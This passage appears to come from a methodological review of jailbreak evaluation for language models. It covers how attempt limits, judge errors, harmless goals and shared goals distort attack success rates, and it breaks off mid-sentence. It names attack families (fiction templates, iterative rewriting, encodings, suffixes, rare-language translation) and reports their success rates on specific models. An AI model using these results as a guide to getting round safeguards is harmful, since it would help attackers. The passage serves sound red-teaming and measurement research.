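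In experiments published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues report a case where changing the attempt limits reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B. One attack used a fixed science-fiction template, and the other rewrote the request over several rounds. The same AI judge scored both using a written rubric.

| Protocol | Fiction template | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
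| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led by 32 points under the original limits and trailed by 50 under the new ones. The revised test is fairer because it allowed both attacks at most five responses per goal, but the comparison is still unequal. The new limits cut rewriting's starting points from five to one and removed most of its attempts, and rewriting uses extra model calls to rewrite prompts and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses.

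The rewriting attack's revised score is 8 goals out of 50. The same judge counted 12 successes when Vicuna received each plain request once. In this form, the attack did no better than asking directly, although the difference of four goals could be due to chance.

The simple formula overestimates the fiction template's success rate over five responses. If every goal had a 32% chance of success on each response, at least one of five responses would succeed for 1 − 0.68⁵, or 85%, of goals. The observed rate was 66%. Differences in difficulty between goals would produce a gap like this if some were much harder than others, though with 50 goals part of it could be noise.

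In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. When they had sent each request once, none of their three judges had counted a single success. With 100 responses per request, the any-success rates were:

- 100% by a keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase;
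- 80% by a trained classifier, which judged one response per request, chosen by a separate scoring model;
- 50% by the AI model with the rubric.

An informal manual check gave about 42%. The judges differ so much partly because a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be incoherent.

Even by the lowest of the three automated figures, half of the requests succeeded at least once, though none had succeeded on the first try. The two results are consistent. If each response had a 0.69% chance of success, half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and sending all 50 requests once would have a 71% chance of producing no successes.

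Nguyen and colleagues list a fixed random seed among their settings and write that the settings stayed the same for the repeated requests. This is puzzling, because a fixed seed would normally make all 100 responses to a request nearly identical. The responses evidently varied, since the number of successes under the keyword rule went from 0 to 50, but a count of distinct responses would show how many real attempts each request received.

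Both experiments used small models from 2023 and the same 50 goals, so each goal accounts for 2 percentage points of the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and claim no statistical significance. The results suggest that attempt limits can change a ranking, but they provide little evidence about which attack is stronger or how current models behave. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the any-success rate against the number of attempts, which would let readers compare two attacks at any limit both curves cover.

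### Reporting a distribution over configurations

Most attacks have settings of their own, such as a choice of template or a number of rounds, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ask researchers to list every configuration they tried, with its success rate, and to add two summary measures:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

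Union Coverage = goals that succeeded under at least one configuration ÷ all goals

The first measure, sensitivity, is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8 has a mean of 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2 has a mean of 40%. The second measure is an any-success rate that counts each configuration as one attempt.

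They tried this on 100 HarmBench goals with two attacks, one that rewrites the request over one to three rounds and one that encodes it.

| Attack and target model | Configurations | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
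| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

In every row, testing only the best configuration would have missed at least 18 goals that succeeded under another. Maple and colleagues point out that an attacker can use several configurations, and that the best rate doesn't show how many more goals the attacker would then reach. They discuss the objection that the best rate is the one that matters because attackers will use the best configuration, and they agree that this rate should stay in the report.

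Their data do not establish their further conclusion that the rewriting templates complement each other, with different templates working on different goals. In the one-round test on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If each template had the same chance on every goal and the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. With three rounds, the observed figure was 88% and the calculated one 93%. Running the best template three times might have succeeded on about as many goals as running each of the three once, and comparing the two would separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra attempts.

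The mean depends on which configurations the designer chose to include. For the code attack on Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise the mean from 7.1% to 21.3% and lower the sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.59, while Union Coverage would stay at 85%. A researcher could therefore make an attack look more or less sensitive by choosing which failing configurations to include. Maple and colleagues ask for a mean under an explicit distribution of variants, but they weight every configuration equally in their own tables.

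The best results for the code attack are also odd, because on all three models they came from settings that, by the paper's own definition, leave all 26 letters unchanged. Those requests were effectively unencoded, with some worked examples in front. The large gap between the best and mean results may mainly reflect small models' failure to read codes, and a plain-request baseline would help settle whether it does. Readers can see that the letters were unchanged from the full list of configurations, which is a good reason to publish it, whatever the merits of the two summary measures.

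### Predicting many attempts from a few

To avoid running 1,000 attempts per goal, a tester might run 100 and estimate the any-success rate for 1,000 by putting each goal's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^1000. This estimate tends to be too low because it assigns a zero chance of success to any goal that failed all 100 attempts. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing all 100, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

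Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the success probabilities vary across goals. They assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α ÷ (α + β), and a small α means that many goals have probabilities close to zero. The tester finds the values of α and β that best fit the number of successes for each goal. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals that have never succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If A(n) is the any-success rate measured with n attempts, the prediction is

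A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts. With α = 0.5, the remaining 40% shrinks to 12.6% after 1,000 attempts, so the predicted rate is 87%. With α = 0.16, it shrinks only to 27.7%, and the prediction is 72%. A larger α therefore means faster growth. (The paper contains a sentence that has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are clear.)

For the test, Feng and colleagues used 159 HarmBench goals and all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per goal in each combination to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of those attempts and predicted the rate for 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. They also predicted how many attempts it would take to succeed on 95% of goals. In three cases, the predictions from 200 attempts were 466,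 382 and 197, compared with true numbers of 484, 320 and 223.

The fitted curves help explain why rankings can depend on the number of attempts. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack added a machine-written suffix to the request and another randomly changed the request's letters. With the HarmBench judge, the fitted distributions imply one-shot success rates of about 27% for the suffixes and 15% for the letter changes. But the letter changes had overtaken the suffixes by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. The fitted α was 0.37 for the letter changes and 0.16 for the suffixes, so the suffixes succeeded quickly on some goals but made slow progress on the rest.

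The Beta distribution does not always fit. Feng and colleagues checked the fit in all 12 combinations, of which nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. They report that in the cases that did not pass, unusually many goals had observed success rates near 0% or 100%. The predictions for the two failures were still close, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points. The largest error, 6.1 points, was in the marginal case, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. A failed fit is a reason for caution, but passing or failing was a poor guide to the size of the error here.

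Goals that never succeed are a more serious problem for long extrapolations. A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, however small, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as the attempts increase. If a model will never help with 20% of the goals, the true rate can't exceed 80%. A hundred attempts per goal can't distinguish a goal with no chance from one with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The main tests extrapolated only from 100 attempts to 1,000, so they give little support for predictions about a million. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of goals, attack, target model and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

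## How judges and unsuitable goals distort the rates

However a tester combines the attempts, the success rate is based on a judge's verdicts, and some of those are wrong. Unsuitable goals can also distort the rate. If a request is harmless, a helpful answer doesn't show that the model's safeguards failed, even if the judge correctly reports that the model complied. Collecting more responses doesn't correct for wrong verdicts or unsuitable goals.

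### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let t be the true success rate, which is the share of responses that meet the benchmark's definition of success. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. The judge therefore counts TPR × t of all responses correctly as successes and FPR × (1 − t) wrongly, so the expected rate is

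observed rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. Attacks on both models truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet one model appears to have a success rate of 46% and the other 60%. Only one pair of error rates per model fits these figures:

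| Per 100 responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Real failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but most are missed successes on Model A and false alarms on Model B. The scores may therefore not be comparable even if a judge is 80% accurate on every model.

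The judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true success rate t equals FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR). The judge overstates the success rate when t is below that point and understates it when t is above. The point is 40% for Model A's error rates and 75% for Model B's. At low true rates, false positives can make up most of the count. If 2% of plain requests really succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the observed rate is 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the counted successes are false.

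Comparisons between conditions are more reliable if the judge has the same error rates in both. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12 but keeps its direction. When the error rates differ between conditions, the judge's errors can create, hide or reverse a gap.

### Correcting a rate with human labels

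Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

t = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed. The tester estimates the TPR from the responses that people labelled as successes and the FPR from the rest. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 50% for Model B.

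Suppose the tester instead pools the human labels from both models and gets a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The corrected rates are then 38% for Model A and 62% for Model B. The true rates are equal, but the correction has widened the measured gap from 14 points to 23. The tester therefore has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, framing or language being compared.

A simpler adjustment multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does this, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends it. The adjustment removes false positives but does not restore successes the judge missed, so the two models' adjusted rates would be 38% and 45%. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. With the same TPR and FPR, the judge's precision on Model B would fall from 75%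 to 25% if the true rate were 10%.

The full correction assumes that the labelled successes are typical of all successes, and the labelled failures of all failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states this assumption for the same formula. Labelling only the responses that the judge flagged would break this assumption, but the labelled sample can have a different share of successes from the test. The human labellers also need to use the same definition of success as the benchmark.

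The estimated error rates are uncertain, and that uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. With n judged responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[O(1 − O) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

where O is the observed rate. Suppose the judge assesses 500 independent responses from Model B, and people label 100 successes and 100 failures. The observed rate of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points, but the corrected rate has one of 5.8. Even with unlimited judged responses it would stay at 4.6 points, because only more human labels can reduce the last two terms.

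At 200 labels per condition, separate estimates for a grid of 4 scenarios and 3 models would need 2,400 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled successes and ten labelled failures, then labelling more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. If attacks on Model B succeeded only 10% of the time, the best split would be about 14 failures to each success, which would be practical because failures would be plentiful.

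More labelling won't help if the judge can't tell successes from failures. A judge that always answered "failure" would be 95% accurate on a model that resists 95% of attacks, but its TPR and FPR would both be zero, and the correction would require dividing by zero.

### When a framing changes the judge's mistakes

Crossing the factors pairs every framing with the same goals and system prompts, but the judge may still score some framings less accurately than others, because a framing often changes the style of the response. For example, a model asked for a story may write one with a sinister tone but no usable help, and the judge may mistake the tone for compliance.

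Suppose plain requests and stories both have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% on both. If its false positive rate is 2% on plain answers and 15% on stories, the observed success rates are 19.6% and 30%, a false framing effect of about 10 points. In a logistic regression, this error would appear as part of the scenario's main effect. If the judge misread only one model's stories, the error could look like an interaction between model and scenario. Adding goals or repeats would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it.

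Judges react to style. In a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, three small models rated the general quality of 150 answers from 1 to 10, then rated versions rewritten in a fearful tone that were meant to keep the same information. Each model's average rating fell, by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. Rating quality is a different task from judging harm, but a similar test would be easy to run on a jailbreak judge by changing the format or tone of saved responses, keeping their content the same, and checking whether the verdicts change.

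Judges can also make errors specific to one target model or attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who found that their judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful but rarely made such errors on other models. In the same paper, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. An attack succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

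*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this more widely. It used 100 goals from HarmBench on four open-weight models, with four attacks and repeated plain requests. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, as harmless. (The paper attaches the 78% to the harmful responses. But it also reports that the counts fall from the mildest of five ratings to the most severe, which would be impossible if only 22% were in the two harmless ratings.)

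Four other judges then assessed a balanced subset of 2,746 labelled responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance on average, and that their accuracy varies with the attack, the target model and the topic. The average reflects accuracy on difficult cases, because the sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that most judges would get right. For the same reason, the sample cannot show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The variation between conditions matters more for a factorial benchmark, because it makes a single correction for all conditions unreliable.

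### One attack, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues report an extreme case of disagreement between judges. They tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 goals. One attack translated each goal into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, which are languages with relatively little training data, and translated the responses back into English. Over the 150 combinations of goal and model, the three judges counted:

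| Judge | What it counts as a success | Successes, of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | No listed refusal phrase | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | A high risk score, learned from human preferences between answers | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | A specific and convincing answer to the request | 4 | 2.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Under the keyword rule, a goal also counted as a success if any of its four responses passed, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

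Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that a separate scoring model had picked for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase and repeats the request's harmful wording, but it gives the attacker no new information. Under the rubric, a response without any helpful information counts as a refusal, so a bare translation scores zero.

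In the published counts, the classifier marked 40 of the 50 Vicuna responses as successes, but 31 of the 50 were translations. It must therefore have wrongly counted at least 21 translations as successes. A reader who saw only the classifier's result might conclude that rare languages defeat Vicuna's safeguards, when much of that result came from the model misunderstanding the task.

The 2.7% may not be the true rate either. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and a strict judge can miss real successes. That judge was also not the strictest on every attack. On a fictional template, it counted 56 successes out of 150 and the classifier counted none. The judges disagree partly because they define success differently. A keyword rule measures whether the model refused and the rubric measures whether it helped, so an attack can do well on the first and badly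 on the second even when both are applied correctly.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* compared judges with a single human standard, using 596 labelled responses from HarmBench. A trained classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the successes it counted were real, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. When three general chat models acted as judges, 81% to 94% of the successes they counted were real, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes. The weakest would report six or seven successes for every 100 real ones.

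### How much of a score depends on the judge

If judges disagree this much, a tester may learn more by adding a second judge than by collecting another thousand responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated this trade-off for AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark. AILuminate's requests are plain, so these results concern ordinary safety scores, not jailbreaks.

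The experiment used four models' answers to 36 prompts. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three AI judges assessed each response, with several wordings of their instructions and repeated runs. Messing then estimated how much each source contributed to the variance of the benchmark's average score.

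| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Responses in the same hazard category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve judges together account for 73% of the variance. When Messing left out one judge at a time, their combined share stayed between 68% and 83%, so a single unusual judge does not explain the result. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and judges disagreed mostly on borderline cases. Random variation between repeated runs was large for individual responses, but it mostly cancelled out in the average and accounted for less than 0.5% of the average's variance.

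Messing used these estimates to project the cost and standard error of 360 possible designs. Messing started from the usual design, in which one judge assesses each of the 141 responses once with one set of instructions.

| Design | Cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 1× | – |
| Fewer responses, more judges | 1× | 9% lower |
| 141 responses, 3 judges, 3 wordings, 1 run | 9× | 49% lower |
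| 141 responses, 3 judges, 5 wordings, 8 runs | 120× | about 5% lower again |

The third design needs 1,269 judge calls and gets nearly all the available improvement, while the full factorial costs 13 times as much and adds little. But the best reallocation of the original budget gains only 9%, so adding judges is mainly worthwhile when the budget increases.

These percentages come from three judges and 141 responses, too few to establish a general rule. They also measure how consistently responses are scored, not how accurately. Three judges that made the same mistakes would agree perfectly. MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work, has scored AILuminate with a single evaluator of its own since version 1.2, so the percentages may not apply to the benchmark's current scores.

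The 43.8% also matters more for a model's absolute score than for a ranking. A judge that is equally strict with every model shifts all their scores in the same direction, and most of that shift cancels out when the models are compared. A judge distorts a ranking when it is stricter with one model than with another. Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not estimate this interaction between judge and target model, so it can't show how far rankings would change.

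### Checking judges against human labels

A tester needs human labels from many conditions to find out whether a judge is right and not just consistent. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HAJailBench, which has 11,100 labelled responses. They cover 100 harmful goals, 12 ways of presenting them (11 attacks and the plain request) and 11 target models. There are 13,200 possible combinations, but Lin and colleagues deliberately left some out.

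A person first rated each response from 1 (completely safe) to 10 (direct, detailed unsafe help), and two AI judges also rated it. If any two of the three ratings differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the AI ratings.

Lin and colleagues then measured how well various judges agreed with the final labels, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

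κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Judge | κ |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 |
| Three-role debate using Qwen3-14B | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.05 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | −0.01 |

The last three are models trained specifically to classify unsafe content, yet two of them agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict. Such training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model is suited to judging jailbreak responses. Lin and colleagues designed the debate system themselves. One agent argues that a response is unsafe, another defends it, and a third decides. The system came close to GPT-4o at about 46% of the estimated cost.

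GPT-4o's score may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o was one of the two AI judges whose ratings determined which responses got a second review. That review could correct a mistake by the first person if GPT-4o's rating differed. But if GPT-4o made the same mistake and the other AI judge gave a similar rating, the mistake stayed in the labels and counted as agreement.

Kappa can't replace the TPR and FPR in the correction. In the example, the judge has a kappa of exactly 0.6 on both Model A and Model B, although one appears to score 46% and the other 60%. Human labels like those in HAJailBench could supply separate error rates for each attack and model, but the samples would often be small. Plain requests, for instance, succeeded only 4.9% of the time, so with at most 100 of them per model, a typical model would have about five real successes from which to estimate the TPR.

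Annotators also use different standards for labeling a response harmful. HAJailBench's annotators considered whether a response would materially help someone cause harm. Annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for willingness to comply and could mark a response as harmful even if its instructions would not work. A judge's error rates under one of these standards do not carry over to the other.

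### Goals that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate is misleading if the goals are unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 types of content that AI companies' policies restrict. The original study reported that, without any attack, success rates were 31% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna-7B, and between 80% and 94% for some categories. The prompts suggest that these baselines were high because some requests were harmless, rather than because the models were very unsafe. Those on adult content included requests for tips on using dating apps and an explanation of how paid subscriptions work.

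The political prompts were meant to test OpenAI's rules on campaigning and lobbying. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten with the policy that was probably in force at the time, and found that complying would clearly have broken it for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Several prompts named no candidate or audience and asked only whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, so the model could say yes without writing any.

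The original study reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as failures to enforce an explicit ban. But a model that refused the one prompt that clearly violated the policy and answered the other nine would produce a 90% success rate, even though it arguably never broke the policy.

The split of one, seven and two is debatable. One of the two "clearly acceptable" prompts asks for policy proposals for a candidate, and it was labelled that way partly because Llama 3 responded by asking for more details. Another model might have written the proposals, so the assessment depends on one model's response as well as on the goal. Other readers could group some prompts differently, but they would still have trouble finding ten clear tests of the policy.

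Crossing makes a bad goal more influential because it copies the goal into every cell. In the worked example, each of the 20 goals appears in 20 prompts and 300 responses. If models always answer harmless goals, and these make up a share h of the list, then

observed rate = h + (1 − h) × success rate on the harmful goals

If harmless goals always count as successes, they inflate the measured rate as a judge with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of h would, where h is the share of harmless goals. Two harmless goals out of 20 would turn a true rate of 5% into a measured rate of 14.5% in every scenario, under every system prompt and for every model. This consistency can make the inflated rate look like a robust finding.

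Harmless goals can reverse the apparent effect of a framing. Suppose 4 of the 20 goals are harmless, and the model answers all of them when asked plainly, which the benchmark counts as successes. A story framing doubles success on the harmful goals, from 5% to 10%, but its suspicious style makes the model refuse 30% of the harmless requests. The overall success rate is then 24% for plain requests and 22% for stories, so the framing appears to make the model safer.

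The easiest protection is to check each goal against the written policy before combining it with system prompts and scenarios, which in the example means reading 20 goals instead of 400 prompts. A goal that every model answers when asked plainly should be checked again. This would have flagged the two unrestricted categories in the 2023 ChatGPT grid, one of which was political campaigning. But whether to remove a goal should depend on the policy, because removing goals just because they succeeded would make any model look safer. If an unsuitable goal is found after the run, dropping its 20 prompts from a crossed grid leaves the other 19 goals balanced.

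Even when every goal is clearly harmful, comparing success rates across categories can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts, so one category may be much harder than another. A higher rate for fraud than for hate speech may only mean that the fraud requests were milder. The comparison is easier to interpret if each category's goals are a representative sample of what users ask, because the rates then show how often the model complies with each kind of harmful request in use.

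## How much independent evidence the grid contains

The precision of a success rate depends partly on how many goals it covers. In the example, 5 system prompts and 4 scenarios put each of the 20 goals into 20 prompts. Results for the same goal tend to be similar, because many of its prompts will succeed if the target model readily helps with that goal, and most will fail if the model firmly refuses it. The 400 results therefore provide less information than results from 400 different goals would.

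### From 400 prompts to 47

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of two prompts that share a goal. It equals the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between goals. It is 0 if all goals are equally difficult and 1 if each goal either succeeds in all its prompts or fails in all of them. With m prompts per goal, the design effect mentioned earlier is the factor by which the variance of the overall success rate exceeds that of independent results:

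design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of prompts ÷ design effect

With 20 prompts per goal and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.4 = 8.6, and the effective sample size is 400 ÷ 8.6, or about 47. At a 30% success rate, the approximate 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n), which is 4.5 percentage points for 400 independent results and 13 points for 47.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin (points) |
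|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 138 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 83 | 9.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.6 | 47 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20.1 |

Adding prompts for the same goals soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of goals divided by ρ. Here that limit is 50, and the grid has nearly reached it. Collecting five responses to every prompt would give 2,000 responses, but the effective sample size would still be below 50. With the same ρ, MMJailBench's 16,320 prompts from 272 goals would have an effective sample size of about 660.

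The formula assumes that every goal has the same number of prompts and that any two prompts with the same goal are equally correlated. Two prompts that also share a scenario probably behave more alike than two that share only the goal, but using the average correlation over all same-goal pairs corrects for this. The formula also assumes that the goals are independent of one another, and it is harder to correct for goals that are near-copies.

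Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same effect in ordinary capability tests. One of them, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, much like a set of goals that each appear in several presentations. The standard error that allowed for the shared problems was 1.88 times the one that treated all 2,500 questions as independent. That ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of about 700. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05. (*evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, links the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller found it for questions that share a passage.)

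### These 20 goals, or harmful goals in general

The 13-point margin applies to a claim about goals beyond the 20 in the test. A claim about only these 400 prompts has a much smaller margin, because the only uncertainty is whether the same prompts would give the same results again. If differences between goals account for 40% of the variance in results, differences between prompts with the same goal for 20%, and chance for the other 40%, the margin for the 400 prompts is 2.8 points. Collecting five responses per prompt would reduce it to 1.3. The usual calculation gives 4.5 points, which is wider than necessary for a claim about these prompts but much too narrow for one about other goals.

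Most people who read a benchmark result want a conclusion that holds beyond the items tested, and psychologists have long faced the same problem. Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that language researchers treated the words in their experiments as the only words of interest, yet drew conclusions about language in general. Another researcher would have picked other words, so the choice of words adds uncertainty just as the choice of volunteers does. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made a similar case in 2012 about social psychology, where a few photographs may stand for a whole category of people, and showed that ignoring the variation among such items can produce far too many false positives.

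Statisticians call a factor random if its levels represent a wider set, and fixed if the claim is about those levels themselves. Miller treats questions as random, assuming that they come from an infinite, unseen population of questions.

Benchmark goals aren't a random sample from any population. People write them, copy them from older benchmarks or, as MLCommons did, screen them by their results. No margin of error can make up for a list that leaves out whole kinds of harm. Treating the goals as fixed doesn't solve this problem either, because it removes the variation between goals from the calculation while readers still apply the result to goals that nobody tested.

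One can reasonably read the wider margin as an estimate of how much the rate might change if the same people wrote another 20 goals in the same way. It doesn't include any bias in how they choose goals. The margin can also be too wide. If a company has exactly 20 prohibited outputs and tests all of them, there are no other goals to generalise to. If the designer deliberately took four goals from each of five harm categories, another set would have the same mix, so only the variation within categories should count.

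### Factors with very few levels

The same choice arises for system prompts and scenarios. An airline that tests its own system prompt can treat it as fixed, but a researcher who tests five system prompts and makes a claim about system prompts in general has a sample of five.

Suppose the success rates under the five system prompts are 18%, 24%, 30%, 34% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 9.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 4.4 points. Five values give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is replaced by 2.78, from the t distribution. The margin of error is then 12 points, before any allowance for variation among the goals. With only two system prompts, at 20% and 40%, the multiplier is 12.7 and the margin is 127 points, too wide to be useful.

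For most grids, it is best to treat system prompts and scenarios as fixed and to name them in the claim, as in "under these five system prompts and these four framings". A claim about a whole category, such as fictional stories, still needs several texts from that category.

### Averaging and resampling by goal

The simplest way to allow for shared goals is to work out one success rate per goal and treat those rates as the data. Suppose that the numbers of successes out of 20 for the 20 goals are

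0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 15, 17, 17

The overall rate is 120 out of 400, or 30%. The 20 rates have a standard deviation of 30.1 points, so the standard error is 30.1/√20, or 6.7 points. The margin of error is 13.2 points with the usual multiplier of 1.96, and 14.1 points with 2.09, the t multiplier for 20 values. These counts imply a ρ of 0.39.

Miller's clustered standard error does nearly the same thing and also works when goals have different numbers of prompts. The analyst subtracts the overall rate from every result, adds up the differences within each goal, squares each goal's total and adds the squares. The analyst then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of results to get the standard error.

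Resampling by goal, also called a cluster bootstrap, needs no formula for the standard error:

1. Draw 20 goals at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 results for every goal drawn.
3. Calculate the overall success rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

For the counts above, the interval would run from about 18% to 43%. Drawing individual prompts instead of whole goals would narrow it to roughly 26% to 34%, because that would again treat the 400 results as independent.

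Both methods become unreliable with few goals, especially when a few of them produce most of the successes. Suppose one of 20 goals succeeds in all its prompts and the others in none. The success rate is 5%, and the interval from the goal averages is −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates. Resampling gives 0% to 15%. The standard exact interval for one success in 20 is 0.1% to 25%, so resampling greatly understates how high the true rate could be. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary when there are many questions and the sampling is simple, but 20 goals is not many. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advised in 2025 against using normal-theory intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

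A test with many goals and few prompts for each avoids much of this. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested image-based attacks on 313 different harmful requests. One attack on GPT-4o, with one response per request, had a success rate of 28%, with an interval of 24% to 34%. That interval is less than half as wide as the one for the 400-prompt grid, even though it is based on fewer responses. When they collected three responses per request, they averaged the three before testing for differences, so the repeats did not count as extra requests.

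### Mixed-effects models

Averaging by goal gives a margin for one rate. To estimate the effects of system prompts and scenarios at the same time, analysts often use a mixed-effects model, which has both fixed and random terms. A simple version of the earlier logistic regression is

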